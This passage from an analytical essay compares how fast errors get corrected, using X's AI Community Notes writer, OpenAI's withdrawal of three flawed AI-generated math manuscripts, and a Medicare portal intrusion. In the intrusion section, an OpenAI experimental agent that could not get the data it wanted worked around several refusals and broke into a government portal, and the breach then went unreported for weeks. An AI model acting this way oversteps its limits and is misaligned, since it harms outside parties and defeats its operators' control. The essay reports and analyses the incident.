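| Small | 428 | 10.1 hours | up to 125 minutes | 24% |
| Large | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | up to 78 minutes | 53% |
| Extra large | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | up to 52 minutes | 70% |
| Largest | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | up to 9 minutes | 73% |

A program that needs two minutes to write a note still starts about ten hours late if it works from the smallest feed. AI writers other than the Community Writer found 64 percent of the posts they wrote about there. Most of the delay comes before the writing starts, much as most of the wholesaler's delay came from detection. The medians describe all the posts in each feed, so they don't show how long a particular post would take to move from the largest to the smallest, but they illustrate how waiting for several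 people to agree that something looks wrong delays a correction. Starting earlier means searching many more posts. The Community Writer discards 83 percent of the largest feed before it drafts anything, including some posts that later get a helpful note from a person.

The 60 percent figure covers only the time until somebody writes a note, which then needs ratings before it becomes visible. The evidence on visible notes is indirect. The Community Writer's helpful notes made up 52 percent of all helpful notes but received 55 percent of the views, or 13 percent more views per note than other writers' helpful notes. Miller and colleagues attribute this difference to the Community Writer's speed. But the program also selects posts partly by how much attention they are getting, and notes on widely read posts get more views however late they arrive. Nobody has published an estimate of how many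 reposts the AI writers prevented.

X shows many more notes than it used to. The daily number of notes rated helpful was 86 percent higher in September 2026 than just before AI writers arrived. Miller and colleagues describe the AI notes as an addition to the human ones, and 42 percent of posts with a helpful note have no human proposal at all. But if the Community Writer's share was still 52 percent in September, everyone else together produced

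$$0.48 \times 1.86 \approx 0.89$$

times as many helpful notes as the whole programme had a year earlier. Human writers may therefore be producing at least a tenth fewer helpful notes than before. Some probably see a decent AI note and move on, which saves effort. Others may have stopped looking. This matters because on 30 percent of the posts with a helpful note, no AI writer had proposed one, and Miller and colleagues say that people do especially well on topics that change quickly or need more background.

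This system judges a note's quality by whether raters found it helpful. In June, 29 percent of the ratings that contributors gave to the Community Writer's notes went to notes that ended up rated helpful, compared with 17 percent for the most successful human writers. The program learned from earlier ratings what contributors like, so its good result on this measure is not surprising. Raters could also like a well-written note that is wrong. A 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines found 97 percent of them entirely accurate, but it examined notes from before AI writers joined.

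The Community Writer also retracts notes quickly. Once a proposed note has three ratings, a separate model estimates every minute whether it will fail, and deletes it if failure is likely enough. Few people have seen the note by then and nobody has relied on it in public, so a wrong deletion wastes little more than the effort of writing it. In February 2026, X added another way to produce notes, described in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), in which an AI drafts a note and people improve it through ratings and suggestions. The June figures exclude these notes.

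### Three manuscripts withdrawn after a day

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* traces the withdrawals to a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. The error had thus affected all three manuscripts before anyone outside the company saw them.

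OpenAI put a notice on each withdrawn file explaining the gap in the proof. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that it also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims and stating more clearly which results depend on which. Accounts differ on who found the error. OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which relays an article in *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. Both may have found it independently, but the difference matters for judging whether the company's own checks work.

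The withdrawal was very fast by the standards of scientific publishing, but it is less clear that the speed prevented much harm. A mathematician needs days or weeks to understand a new proof well enough to build on it, and the summaries alone filled about 40 pages. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts and found seven of them relevant. Because mathematicians read this slowly, probably hardly anyone would have used the three files even if OpenAI had withdrawn them after a week. Other AI agents could have read and used the results within minutes, so a week's delay might do more damage once agents do more of the reading.

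The repair was also unusually easy because all three files were in one online repository that OpenAI controlled, and the company could find out which manuscripts depended on the faulty argument. But it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded, which can keep circulating after a withdrawal.

Checking the manuscripts before publication would have made the speed of withdrawal irrelevant. About 42 percent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the checked manuscripts first. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most worried about the results without a Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 manuscripts,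 2.4 percent of the total, within a day. That figure depends on how much checking people managed in that time, so it isn't a measure of how many manuscripts contain errors.

### An intrusion that went unreported for twelve weeks

The other incident also involved OpenAI, which gave an experimental agent a research question during internal training and testing in June 2026. The question was about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. When the agent couldn't get the figures, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI says it did not intend this, so the break-in was an error from the company's point of view, even though the agent had worked around several refusals to get in.

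Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent entered the portal in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address where the public can report security problems. The agency's staff checked that inbox once a day and first saw the message the following afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a security hole.

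| | Withdrawn manuscripts | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Before publication on 6 October | 19 June |
| Detection | By 7 October | By 12 August |
| Acknowledgement | 7 October, in public | 10 September, by email, and 24 September in public |
| Repair | Withdrawal on 7 October, with notices | Under way by 14 September |
| Remaining harm | Downloaded copies; possible errors in manuscripts without a Lean proof | An outsider's agent had read internal files; damaged trust |

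The hole was confirmed 88 days after the intrusion. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the intrusion and at least another 29 to send its email, and reading and checking that email took the last five. A faster security team at Services Australia could therefore have saved at most five days. The agency could have saved nearly all of the time if its own systems had detected the intrusion. The government's investigation would also examine why they hadn't, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

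OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification validating and investigating the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The month of investigation did not produce a fully accurate message, although waiting can make a correction more accurate. The notification email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords. Less than three weeks later, the company's public apology said the model had accessed credentials, among other things, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). A short warning in August, marked as provisional, would have let the agency fix the security hole and investigate for itself.

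The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to keep a security hole from the public until its owner has closed it, but not a reason to delay telling the owner, who has to make the repair. OpenAI's reporting rules set a slower process for cases that affect outsiders, as Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes. OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better.

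Despite the delay, the known harm was small. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The harm was small because the portal was separate from the systems that process claims and held totals for researchers, not patients' records. The decision about what to store there, made years earlier, limited the harm more than anything that happened in August or September, and the speed of correction played no part. The portal was also an old system, and the responsible minister has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site.

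Luck played a part as well. OpenAI found the intrusion only because another one, at the AI platform Hugging Face in July, had prompted it to search the records of billions of earlier agent runs. And while the hole stayed open, anyone else could have used it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of this was 1 percent a day. Over the 29 days when OpenAI knew about the hole and the agency did not, the chance would have been

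$$1 - 0.99^{29} \approx 25\%.$$

No other intruder is known, which is good news, but the delay was still risky.

### Why publicised incidents are a poor sample

Correcting an error within a day is better than correcting it after twelve weeks, but these two cases can't show that. They differ in almost everything else as well as speed, and the known harm was small in both. They also became public for reasons connected with speed and harm, which distorts any comparison between them or among a longer list of such incidents.

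Suppose 1,000 incidents happen in a year, and teams correct half of them quickly and half slowly. Suppose also that speed makes no difference, so 10 percent of each half do serious harm. Newspapers report every serious incident, plus a fifth of the harmless ones that were corrected slowly, because the delay itself is newsworthy. Readers then hear of 50 quickly corrected incidents, all serious, and 140 slowly corrected ones, of which 50 (36 percent) are serious. They could easily conclude that quick correction is dangerous. If newspapers chose stories differently, the same incidents could make quick correction look far more useful than it is.

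Some incidents never become public. A company has nothing to announce if it finds and repairs its agent's mistake within a minute, or if it never finds the mistake at all. The errors with the longest delays are still undetected today. For other incidents, companies have largely been able to choose whether to report them. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that reporting breaches by their agents was up to them, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI features in both cases here, which may reflect how much it discloses, or how much attention it attracts, as well as how often its models go wrong.

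OpenAI's 29-day delay in notifying Services Australia caused an international scandal, but it is hard to judge what is normal from one famous case. An official audit found that Services Australia had been slower in most of its own cases. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that the agency notified the privacy regulator of 165 data breaches between the financial years 2018–19 and 2024–25, and that in 117 of them (71 percent) it did so 50 or more days after becoming aware of the incident. Those breaches mostly involved customers tricked by impostors, and telling a regulator is different from warning the owner of an open security hole. The audit doesn't excuse OpenAI's delay, but it suggests that slow notification is common among organisations run by people and that blaming it on AI would be a mistake.

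Better samples come from logs kept before anyone knew how things would turn out. The Australian government plans to make AI companies report breaches and misbehaviour by their systems, which should reveal some of the cases companies now keep to themselves, though only those they notice. Wikipedia's records are more complete because its software saves every edit and revert with the time. Geiger and Halfaker could therefore include thousands of repairs too small to make the news. A company could keep similar records of its agents' work by noting, for every correction, when the error entered, when someone noticed it, who had used it by then and when they found out.
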